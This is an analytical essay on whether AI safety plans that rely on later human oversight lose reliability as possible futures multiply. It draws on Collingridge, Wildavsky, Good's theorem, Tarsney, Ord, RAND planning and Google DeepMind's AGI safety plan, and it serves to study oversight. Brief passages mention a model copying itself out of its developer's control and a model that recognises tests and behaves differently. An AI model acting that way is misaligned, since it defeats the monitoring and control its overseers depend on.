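# Safety plans that depend on later human oversight, and strategies that hold across many futures

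## What the argument says

A safety plan for artificial intelligence describes how a developer or government intends to keep a system from doing serious harm. Many of these plans rely partly on people monitoring the system once it exists, judging what it does, and correcting it. One criticism is that such plans become less reliable as more kinds of future become possible, and that measures which would help in many futures deserve more weight. This criticism has no single founding text. It draws on studies of technology policy from around 1980, decision analysis, and recent writing on AI governance, and the people who contributed these ideas did not all reach the same conclusion.

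A developer might train a system more capable than its last one, let a limited number of staff use it, and rely on them to notice and stop anything that goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this plan worked, by the company's own account. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company observed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations from what it had learned, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, gave users more visibility and control, and then restored limited access. The plan worked because somebody saw the failures, understood them well enough to write tests for them, and had the authority and the time to pause the model.

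This is a *contingent plan*, meaning that later events determine or trigger some of its steps, and people must carry those steps out at that time. It depends on *later oversight*, which is people's future work, with or without AI help, to detect, understand and correct what AI systems do. Some writers define oversight more narrowly. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. They add that preventive oversight needs control. For example, an alarm that flags strange behaviour can prevent a failure only if somebody can then intervene. By these definitions, noticing is oversight and stopping the model is control in the developer's plan, but "later oversight" here covers both.

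A *condition* is something that must be true for a step of the plan to work, such as staff reading the logs. A *signpost* is an observable sign that a condition is failing or that the world is moving towards a given future, such as a growing number of unread logs. A *trigger* is the level of a signpost at which the developer has agreed in advance to respond, such as a fifth of the logs going unread. An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to take a stated protective step if a model shows a stated capability.

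A *future* is one way the world could develop, specified by the features that matter to the plan. Planners face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of different futures or how actions lead to outcomes. A *robust strategy* does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is the best in none. As an invented example, suppose strategy A scores 10 if AI progress is slow and 0 if it is fast, strategy B scores 2 and 8, and strategy C scores 6 either way. *Regret* is the difference between a strategy's score in a future and the best score any available strategy could get there. C has a regret of 4 in the slow future and 2 in the fast one, while A has a regret of 8 in the fast future and B has a regret of 8 in the slow one. A planner who put the chance of slow progress above 60% and cared about the average score would choose A, but one who had no idea of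 the chance, or whose colleagues could not agree on it, would have a reason to choose C.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Planners prepare responses only for developments they have foreseen.
2. The range of possible developments grows with time and with the capability of the systems.
3. Responding to any development, foreseen or not, takes people who can see the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time.
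4. Some errors are irreversible.
5. So a contingent plan becomes less reliable as the range of developments widens.
6. Measures that work in many futures, and that ask less of later people, therefore gain in relative value.

A plan can survive a surprise if somebody happens to have prepared for it, improvises well, or repairs the damage afterwards. The argument depends on all three routes being unreliable. If repair were always possible, a developer could keep trying. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that planners do not add new responses as fast as new possibilities appear. Its conclusion is only comparative, so a measure can gain on the alternatives and still be weak.

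The clearest recent statement of the limits of prepared responses is Mengesha (2026), *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper on the safety policies that leading developers publish. Predict-then-act planning assumes accurate forecasts. Under deep uncertainty, it leads either to gridlock, because the parties cannot agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails once events depart from them. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody would know quite how dangerous the situation was, and Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response for it in current policies.

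The support for a widening range is less direct. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, but this concerns the size of the risk, while the premise is about its variety. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on how societies have managed dangerous technologies, comes closer. It argues that when an innovation creates a general capability with many uses, its harms are harder to know early because they depend heavily on how people use it.

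Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight. They say this ability comes from understanding a system's inputs and outputs, its components and their interactions, and how it reacts to different kinds of change. An employee whose job is to approve a decision the machine has already made provides only "a veneer of human oversight". Mengesha argues that growing severity and shorter response times make it undesirable or infeasible for institutions to learn by doing, which is how earlier safety regimes in fields such as nuclear power developed their ability to coordinate.

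### What widens when more futures become possible

The phrase "more possible futures" conflates the number of possible outcomes, how much they vary in value, and how little the planner knows about them. These can change independently, and they affect a plan in different ways.

A system that only answers questions can go wrong in fewer ways than one that also runs code, sends messages and spends money. As the number of possible failures grows, a fixed list of specific responses covers a smaller share of them. But the number matters little if one response can deal with them all. Switching the system off may stop many different malfunctions, provided the switch works and somebody uses it in time.

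The spread of value is the distance between the best and the worst outcome, and it can grow even if the number of possible outcomes stays the same. A scheduling program can be right or wrong whether it schedules a delivery van or a hospital's operating theatres, but the spread is wider for the hospital. A wider spread makes a missed response more harmful, but it also makes a correct late decision more valuable, so it is not by itself a reason against deciding later.

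Planners can be ignorant to different degrees. They may know every possible outcome but have no idea how likely each one is, or they may be in a state of *unawareness*, meaning that they haven't thought of some outcomes at all. Unawareness harms prepared responses most, because planners can't write a trigger for an outcome they haven't thought of. But it need not grow along with the number of outcomes and the stakes. After a year of use, for example, a developer may understand its system much better even though customers have found more uses for it. The premise about a widening range is therefore weaker than it first appears. The number of outcomes and the stakes plausibly grow, but whether planners also fall further behind in knowledge depends on how fast they learn.

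### The case for leaving the choice to later people

The strongest reply, which follows from that last point, is that uncertainty makes a contingent plan look better. People who don't know what is coming have good reason to leave decisions to those who will know more. Measures fixed today commit those later people to choices made in ignorance, and the greater the uncertainty, the more useful it can be to keep a choice open.

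Developers have adopted something close to this as policy. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company does not assume it can predict all future challenges from theory alone and intends to learn by testing systems in the real world. The paused model is fair evidence for this approach, since internal use exposed what the advance evaluations had missed.

Both sides accept that foresight fails, but they disagree about whether the people who come later will be able to choose. If those people have the information, the authority, the time and a working means of intervention, waiting lets them use knowledge that nobody has now. If they lack any of these, the plan leaves the decision to people who cannot make it, and their better knowledge is of little use. The blogger thezvi makes this the main point of disagreement with OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.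 In thezvi's reading, the company assumes that AI will stay a "mere tool" and that humans will remain in control and in the loop, and thezvi does not see how that is viable. This challenges the assumption but does not show it to be false. Evidence is needed to settle whether oversight is in fact weakening.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge raised the same question about technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, it starts from the claim that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it to avoid them. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology easily but know too little about its effects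 to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 its makers and users could easily have changed its design or the way people used it, but no one could have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the effects of driving on social life. Decades later everybody could see those effects, but changing course had become very hard because the car was entrenched. A technology becomes entrenched when others develop around it, until changing it means changing many of them as well.

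*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes further obstacles that Collingridge identified and later readers tend to skip. Competition can narrow the options, because rivals race to perfect one approach and stop looking at others. Experts and firms with a stake in a technology can shield it from criticism, which Collingridge called dogmatism. Projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which planners build power stations for the demand they expect, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the expected demand appears. Because the forecast helped to create the demand, later overseers get little sign that anything was wrong.

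Collingridge did not think better prediction would solve the problem. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, and concluded that people should favour decisions they can easily correct. A decision is *corrigible*, in his sense, when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake does little lasting damage. In practice this means keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown, choosing designs whose performance suffers little from error, and continuing to monitor a technology after adoption. He acknowledged that all of this is usually expensive. This is awkward for both sides of the dispute about AI, because Collingridge agrees that later people should have choices, but on his account they will have them only if somebody pays for them early.

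Croy objects that a developer, who cannot spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, cannot decide how much to spend without some forecast of how frequent and how bad the errors will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Counting options doesn't help, since every decision closes some and opens others. People want more *desirable* options, and they must predict to tell which those are. Croy's more modest advice is to pursue a varied set of development paths while knowledge is scarce and to make sure that some of them are corrigible. The objection seems right against anyone who rejects prediction altogether, but the dilemma remains for a planner who has a little foresight and needs more.

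The historical record is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control. Sometimes the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with pollutants from a new kind of engine. In those cases, regulators lagged behind but caught up. Millions of dirty cars were in use before the cleanup, which counts as success only where nature does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly. In civil aviation and nuclear power, people knew little about the rare disasters, but control was strong because engineers could build in several redundant layers of safety, competent organisations ran the facilities, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. Early genetic engineering research went ahead after a moratorium and a risk assessment, and no catastrophe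 followed, though the article notes that one could also conclude that people took a dangerous step and were lucky.

It places AI among the harder cases, the "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers many different capabilities and regulators can easily target the wrong thing. A developer's plan for a model that only its own staff use is perhaps an intermediate case. The developer alone controls whether the model runs, somewhat like the operator of a reactor, but it has no long operating record of a stable design to learn from.

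### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky saw the failure of foresight as a reason to rely more on responding to dangers after they appear. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) is based on a contrast between anticipation and resilience, which he defines in *Anticipation versus resilience*. Anticipation is control "by a central mind" that tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared and to learn to bounce back. A ban on certain drugs is an example of anticipation, while an industry able to invent new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience. Wildavsky thought resilience was worse than anticipation only when people know what the danger is, when it will come, how it works and how large it will be, and then act on that knowledge.

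He had set out much of the reasoning nine years earlier, in a letter written after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, objected to a standard that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error, since people learn from errors. The evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need for recovery, and it concentrates its response in large organisations whose uniform reaction "is likely to be as wrong as it is late". He proposed variety instead. In energy policy that meant relying on no single source, guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous failures, and expecting to deal with the rest as they came. (He said he held no brief for nuclear power and wanted it judged by the same criteria as any other source; if it looked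 like dominating the industry, he would want to limit it.)

Wildavsky's *resilience* is the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, including harm that nobody predicted. It differs from a contingent plan, which names responses to particular events. Resilience consists of things like spare resources, varied methods and practised people, so it can form part of a robust strategy. Wildavsky did not want to rely on it alone, because he wrote that this would overload the capacity to respond. In the later book, according to its publisher's summary, he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

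Wildavsky's argument is weak when applied to AI because he had recoverable errors in mind. Early models of a machine fail, engineers fix them, and the next generation benefits. He made fun of the opposite attitude by comparing it to a gangster film in which a man's first mistake will be his last. That comparison is accurate for an irreversible error, since nobody learns from it in time to help.

Wildavsky also gave a rule for balancing the two strategies. The more one trusts future generations to choose wisely, or at least no worse than people would today, the more one can rely on resilience and the less one needs to anticipate. With less trust, the burden of anticipation grows steeply, because people today must prevent as many evils as possible from reaching future generations. The rule concerns how well those generations will choose and presupposes that they will still be able to, which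 is disputed in the case of AI.

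## How quickly a contingent plan loses reliability

A contingent plan can fail because one of its conditions does not hold, because something happens that nobody has prepared for, or because an event makes the plan useless before anyone needs it. Simple arithmetic can show roughly how quickly each of these reduces reliability. The numbers in these calculations are invented for illustration and should not be used to estimate the reliability of any real plan.

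### Conditions that must all hold

Suppose a plan depends on eight conditions, such as staff reading the logs and a manager having the authority to stop the model, and each has a 90% chance of holding. If the conditions hold or fail independently, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A reviewer who checked each condition separately would find it likely to hold, even though the plan as a whole would fail more often than it worked. For the plan to have a 90% chance of working, each condition would need about a 98.7% chance of holding.

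More possible futures can make a contingent plan less reliable in two ways. A condition that holds in nearly all of ten futures may hold in a smaller share of forty, and if each condition falls from 90% to 80%, the plan's reliability falls from 43% to 17%. New futures may also add conditions, and four more at 90% each would lower the original plan's reliability from 43% to 28%.

However, real conditions often fail for a shared reason. A developer racing a competitor might cut its monitoring staff, shorten its reviews and overrule its safety managers. With eight conditions at 90% each, the plan's chance of working ranges from 20%, if no two conditions ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a race that breaks every condition, and that the conditions otherwise fail independently, with each still holding 90% of the time overall. The plan then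 has a 62% chance of working. Multiplying the separate chances therefore understates the reliability of a plan whose conditions tend to fail together.

Backups help less, though, when their failures share a cause. Two independent alarms that each fail 10% of the time fail together only 1% of the time. If half of each alarm's failures come from the race, which disables both at once, they fail together slightly more than 5% of the time, and adding more alarms of the same kind can't bring that below 5%.

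Learning helps when people discover a failing condition and repair it in time. If they catch and repair half the failures, the chance that each condition holds rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance that all eight of a plan's independent conditions hold rises from 43% to 66%.

### Responses for only some developments

Suppose planners have responses ready for 8 of 10 equally likely developments, which is 80% of what might happen. The number of equally likely developments then grows to 40, and the planners double their list to 16 responses. Their coverage still falls to 40%. They would have needed 32 responses to stay at 80%.

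The planners can calculate this only if they know about all 40 developments. If they know only the original 10 and have prepared for 8, they will believe their coverage is 80% when it is really 20%. They may not discover the error until something happens that isn't on their list.

Assuming that all developments are equally likely may overstate the fall in coverage. If the original 10 developments still account for 90% of the probability and the 30 new ones share the remaining 10%, then responses to 8 of the old and 8 of the new cover about 75%, a modest loss given that the number of possible developments has quadrupled. But coverage only measures how often the planners will have a response, and a rare development without one could still cause most of the damage.

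One response can also deal with several developments. If switching the system off handles half of the 24 developments that have no response of their own, coverage rises from 40% back to 70%. However, the plan then depends on a single switch, and a fault in it would leave all 12 of those developments uncovered.

Coverage over time depends on how quickly the planners prepare responses compared with how quickly the list of developments grows. Suppose they start with responses to 8 out of 10 developments, then prepare 6 new responses a year while the list grows by 10. Coverage falls to 70% after one year and 65% after three, and eventually approaches 60%, the ratio of new responses to new developments. With 9 new responses a year, it would instead rise to 88% after three years.

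### Events that void the plan

A plan may also become void at a time nobody can predict. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of an event that voids it, such as the theft of a model whose safety depended on the developer's staff controlling access. The chance that the plan still holds after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and it falls below one half in the seventh year. If the plan also depends on eight independent conditions, each 90% likely to be met, the chance that all eight are met is 43%, and the chance that the plan works if needed after ten years is 35% of that, or 15%. This multiplication is valid only if the voiding event is not already covered by one of the eight conditions, since otherwise it counts the same failure twice.

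A constant 10% is a strong assumption, and uncertainty about the rate makes the long run look better. Suppose the true yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of surviving ten years is 51%, because the plan will probably last if the rate is 1%. Ten uneventful years would also be evidence for the lower rate, and would reduce the planner's estimate for the eleventh year to about 3%. This inference requires the underlying rate to stay the same, so ten uneventful years with weak systems are poor evidence about the first year with a strong one.

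Repair changes the result more. If people who find the plan void have a 50% chance each year of replacing it with a working one, the chance that some plan is in force settles at about 83% instead of falling towards zero. Whether this is good enough depends on whether people can reverse the errors made while no working plan was in force.

### Tarsney's model of nullifying events

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses the same kind of decay to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions may affect the far future. The natural objection is that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney cites studies in which forecasts became less accurate as they reached further ahead, though he notes that no data set of forecasts spans a century or more.

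He compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, which he assumes yields 10,000 years of healthy life, and he uses this benefit as his unit of value. The second is reducing risks to the survival of civilisation, which he assumes does good only in the far future, beginning 1,000 years from now. It raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists at that date. This difference lasts until the first *nullifying event*, after which it no longer matters whether the intervention succeeded. One example is a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the intervention saved. Another is the evolution of a new intelligent species, which would take the place of the lost civilisation if the intervention had failed.

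Tarsney's formula for the expected value of the intervention, L, is

EV(L) = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ · n((t − tₗ)s)] × e^(−rt) dt

with the integral running from t = 0, the start of the far future, to the date when the universe can no longer support life. Here p is the amount by which the intervention changes the probability of survival to t = 0. The value of civilisation on Earth per year is vₑ, and vₛ is the yearly value per settled star. Settlement begins at time tₗ and spreads at speed s, and the function n gives the number of stars within the distance reached. The last factor, e^(−rt), is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time t, if such events occur at a constant rate of r a year. A 10% yearly chance of a voiding event corresponds to an r of about 0.105.

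The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, while e^(−rt) shrinks exponentially. The exponential always wins in the end, but if r is small a great deal of value can accumulate first. Tarsney sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately pessimistic figure. He gets it by supposing that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it did nothing else, and working out what share of that labour $1 million would buy. On these assumptions the far-future spending beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event in some 7,400 years. If civilisation never leaves the solar system, the formula reduces to

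EV(L) = p × vₑ × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

and r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one event in some 83 million years.

Tarsney argues that people should be uncertain about r, and that even small chances of favourable values are enough to make the intervention worth more on average. For example, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of interstellar settlement and, given settlement, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most a millionth per year, the intervention is worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programme. He finds this uncomfortable because the conclusion may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

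The model supports the argument about contingent plans by confirming that a small, steady rate of disruption can largely determine the result of a calculation over long periods. In some ranges, cutting r to a tenth multiplies the intervention's value by ten thousand. The model also corrects the argument, because whether something is worth doing also depends on how fast the stakes grow during the decay.

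Tarsney's analysis is not evidence that AI oversight decays at any particular rate, or at all. The nullifying events he considers fall in a period that begins a thousand years from now, about which he assumes people can foresee only broad trends, whereas a developer's plan may have to work next year. A nullifying event also need not be a failure, since the arrival of a replacement civilisation is in a sense good news. Tarsney treats ignorance as the main obstacle to influencing the far future, because he thinks a perfectly informed person would almost certainly find some way to do it. For a plan that relies on later oversight, lack of power may matter just as much.

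Fixing one problem at a time is also less valuable when disruption is frequent. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that, under a range of assumptions, believing that existential risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it. A plan saved from one threat lasts another ten years on average if the yearly chance of an event that voids it is 10%, but only two if the chance is 50%. Pessimism about later oversight therefore gives little reason to make a small repair to it, and more reason to take measures that lower the chance of disruption in every later year.

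### Good's theorem and the value of waiting

All of this counts against leaving decisions to later people. The main theoretical result in favour of doing so is the British statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal planner's decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions of the idea to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and the statistician L. J. Savage.

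The planner can either choose an act now or first see the result of an experiment that costs nothing. Let f(j, k) be the contribution to expected value from choosing act j in the event that the experiment has result k. Someone who chooses now must pick a single act for all the results, and gets the largest total that any one act offers. Someone who waits can pick the best act for each result separately. In symbols,

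Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of choosing now. Waiting is never worse than choosing now, because a planner who waits can still pick the same act whatever the result. It is better unless one act would be best for every result.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to planners who revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence. This matters for oversight because people who watch an AI system will usually have hints, rather than proof, of what it is doing.

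Good's other assumptions are harder to meet. The information must be free, which it often isn't if getting it requires delay. Gathering it must not change what success depends on, so a system that behaves differently when it detects a test would be a problem. The same acts must be available before and after the information arrives, and Collingridge's dilemma concerns cases in which they are not. The planner must also update correctly and choose the best act. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" because the presuppositions of the proof can fail.

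Unawareness is another exception. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) showed that information can have negative value for someone who hasn't thought of some possible events, even if they have correct probabilities for the rest and understand the available actions and payoffs. For instance, overseers who have never considered that a model might recognise a test could see a clean result, relax their monitoring, and end up less safe than if they hadn't run the test.

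Economists who study investment reach a conclusion similar to Good's about flexibility. They call the freedom to delay, expand or abandon a project a *real option*. Other things being equal, its value rises with the spread of possible outcomes, but only if the holder can back out, because that lets them take the gains and avoid the losses.

### How good the oversight has to be

Suppose a project has an equal chance of gaining 10 and losing 30. Without oversight its expected value is −10, so doing nothing, which is worth 0, is better. Now add overseers who stop the bad case with probability q, before it does any harm and at no cost. The expected value becomes

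½ × 10 − ½ × (1 − q) × 30 = 5 − 15(1 − q)

This is above zero only if q is greater than two thirds, or 67%. If the possible loss grows to 90 while the gain stays at 10, q must be above 89%. If the gain and the loss both double, to 20 and 60, the threshold stays at 67%.

| Gain and loss | q needed | Value if q = 50% | Value if q = 80% | Value if q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 67% | −2.5 | 2 | 5 |
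| 10 and 90 | 89% | −17.5 | −4 | 5 |
| 20 and 60 | 67% | −5 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 and 30 | 33% | 2.5 | 7 | 10 |

With perfect oversight, the size of the loss doesn't matter, and real-option theory is right that a wider spread of outcomes is better. With imperfect oversight, doubling both the gain and the loss doubles the project's value, whether positive or negative, and leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold rises when the loss grows faster than the gain or the bad case becomes more likely. Raising the chance of the bad case from one half to three quarters has the same effect on the threshold as tripling the loss, so q must again be above 89%.

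These are averages, so a developer that could survive a loss of 30 but not one of 60 would have reason to ask for more than 67% in the doubled case. Overseers can also stop good projects by mistake. If they stop 20% of them, the original threshold rises from 67% to 73%.

In the earlier example, a plan with eight independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, has a q of 43%, which is far too low for any of the first three projects in the table. To raise q to 67%, each condition would have to hold about 95% of the time, and to raise it to 89%, about 98.5%. If the only weakness were a 10% yearly chance of a voiding event, oversight that began perfect would be too unreliable after two years for the project that risks 90, and after four years for the original project. So a modest increase in the possible loss can make an adequate plan inadequate, even if the overseers don't change. The actual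 value of q for AI systems has to be measured.

The project's value also depends on which failures the overseers stop. Suppose the bad case is equally likely to be a loss of 10 or a loss of 50, so the average is still 30. If overseers stop 80% of each, the project is worth 2. If they stop every small loss but only 60% of the large ones, they still stop 80% of failures overall, but the project is worth nothing. Test results that average over all failures can hide this difference, especially if the systems that could do the most damage are also the hardest to understand.

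Learning can make a project worth running even if it is a bad bet today. If q is 60%, the original project is worth −1. If running it once raises q to 80%, every later run is worth 2, so one later run more than offsets the first. However, if a loss would end the series, the first run has a 20% chance of ending it before anyone can use what was learned.

Instead of doing nothing or going ahead with overseers watching, the developer could find out which case it faces before it starts. If it could do so without giving anything up, the project would be worth 5 without anyone having to stop it. Good's theorem supports this kind of waiting at least as strongly as it supports launching and monitoring, so anyone who cites the value of information in support of a quick release also has to explain why the information will not arrive without one.

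A wider range of futures supports the argument against contingent plans when developments that nobody has prepared for multiply faster than responses, when possible losses grow relative to gains, or when the wider range includes new possibilities that planners haven't thought of. If gains and losses grow in proportion, that alone doesn't support the argument. Uncertainty that will clear up while people can still act weakens it.

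### Ord on when to do the work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to when people should work on a distant danger. In his example, someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the main risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and how best to deal with it, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. An hour of specific work therefore tends to be worth more when the threat is close.

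Some early work avoids this problem. Correcting a wrong course does more good the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation improve all later work, and early investment or recruitment can multiply the labour available later. Ord also included research that must go through many stages in order, since extra effort later can't speed it up, though he was least sure how much weight to give this. Money, political influence and committed supporters hold their value particularly well because they can be used against whatever danger emerges. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much. These figures were his rough judgements and did not come from a model.

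A detailed response written today for a poorly understood system may be wasted even if later overseers are fully able to carry it out. But general resources, such as money, recruits and influence, are useful only if those overseers exist and have time to use them. These resources can also be lost together, since a movement that loses its public credibility may lose all three at about the same time.

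Ord also allowed that some early research on specific risks is worthwhile even if its own results turn out to be useless, because it improves later work. It does this by showing whether a risk is real and which parts deserve attention, or by giving the subject enough academic standing to attract more researchers.

Timing was also easier to plan in 2014, when Ord relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040 and reasoned that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval ran from 3 years to 100. He warned that waiting for this uncertainty to resolve would not work, because it probably won't resolve until events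 are under way, when only "the most knee-jerk responses" will be possible. Good's theorem is of little help here, since the information comes after most useful actions are no longer possible.

In the essay, Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. At that discount, a slow project with a large payoff can still be the best choice. He recommended less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to today's world, because companies, technologies and governments could be different if transformative AI arrives later. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he accepted that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, and argued for a balanced portfolio.

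## Listing the conditions a plan rests on

Arithmetic about a plan's conditions helps only planners who know what those conditions are, and few plans list them. Around 1990, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a way to find them while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps, and James Dewar refined it in a 2002 book of the same name. The method tests plans that are already written. RAND defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan, which is close enough to what this report calls a condition.

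### The five steps

Planners first find the assumptions. Some are written in the plan, and its writers can supply others if asked. To find the rest, Dewar and colleagues suggest looking at each choice in the plan and asking what the world would have to be like for that choice to be right. An army that chooses to stress attack over defence must be assuming something about its enemies or its weapons. A promise to produce excellent soldiers doesn't help identify assumptions, because no army would choose to produce bad ones. Apparent facts can also be assumptions, such as the statement that Iraq has 3,304 tanks, which depends on indirect measurement.

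Next, planners mark the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* and *vulnerable*. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change a great deal without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the plan's lifetime. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but that assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would have operated in much the same way without them. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing. RAND found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, 15 stated and 8 unstated. Among the published examples, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing.

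To find out what was vulnerable, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine they had just woken from 30 years' sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did, and the questions revealed what they thought might have changed. Dewar and colleagues warn against treating this step as prediction, since its purpose is to identify what *could* happen. They think outsiders may do it better than people who know the organisation well.

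The last three steps give each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption a signpost, a *shaping action* that helps keep it true, and a *hedging action* that prepares for its failure. Dewar illustrates them with a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost that the patio may be a mistake. If the car is unreliable, repairing it beforehand is a shaping action, and asking whether a neighbour's car would be available is a hedging action.

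Hedging takes the most work, because planners have to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there. It can also undermine shaping. For example, someone facing a wild animal may do best to shape its behavior by standing still and looking fierce, and hedging by backing away to get a head start may provoke the attack. A shaping or hedging action can wait if a signpost will give enough warning, or if people can carry it out quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise, planners should consider taking it now.

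The evidence that the procedure works comes mainly from its developers' own cases. In 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume an endless boom. He was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar and colleagues admit that watching one plan over time cannot prove the method's worth without a competing plan for comparison.

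### Google DeepMind's plan

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, intends to prevent severe harm from systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan covers misuse by people and *misalignment*, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It makes five assumptions about AI progress:

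1. Developers will keep building advanced AI in the present way, through learning and search with growing amounts of computation and data.
2. Progress will not stop at the level of the most capable humans.
3. Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and it could be by 2030.
4. AI that automates research could make progress accelerate.
5. General capabilities will not jump suddenly if inputs such as computation and research effort rise gradually.

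The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. This relies on *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. For example, two copies of a model can point out flaws in each other's answers. The second is to contain a model that is misaligned anyway, by restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Monitors that use few resources check everything and pass the most suspicious cases to more capable monitors that use more.

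By Dewar's test, two of the five assumptions are load-bearing for safety, namely that the present approach will continue to dominate and that capabilities will not jump. If AI stalls at human level or progress never accelerates, Google DeepMind will have prepared for a danger that does not arrive. If progress within the present approach slows drastically, much of the research will lose its relevance, but Shah and colleagues expect the plan to fail "relatively gracefully" because the danger will shrink too. They are much less comfortable with a new approach replacing the present one, which would force them to rethink the plan fundamentally. A single leap from chatbots to AI that can do all economic work would very likely cause a major problem they had not foreseen.

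Shah and colleagues consider the evidence against large jumps "relatively robust". They found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% on a single task in one step, and the two they describe each involved a roughly tenfold increase in training computation. The plan can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Those limits could serve as signposts if someone put numbers on them.

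Other conditions are easier to miss, and in this paper some of them follow the words "as long as". Google DeepMind expects to foresee the risks it has postponed addressing as long as safety research accelerates alongside capabilities. Its approach to misuse should extend to new dangers as long as its staff identify them before they cause severe harm. The misuse measures also depend on dangerous capabilities arising in models from large central developers, and on other developers taking similar precautions, because otherwise a criminal could use a less secure system. The two lines of defence are also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes alignment as an open scientific problem and AI control, the containment of possibly misaligned systems, as a nascent field.

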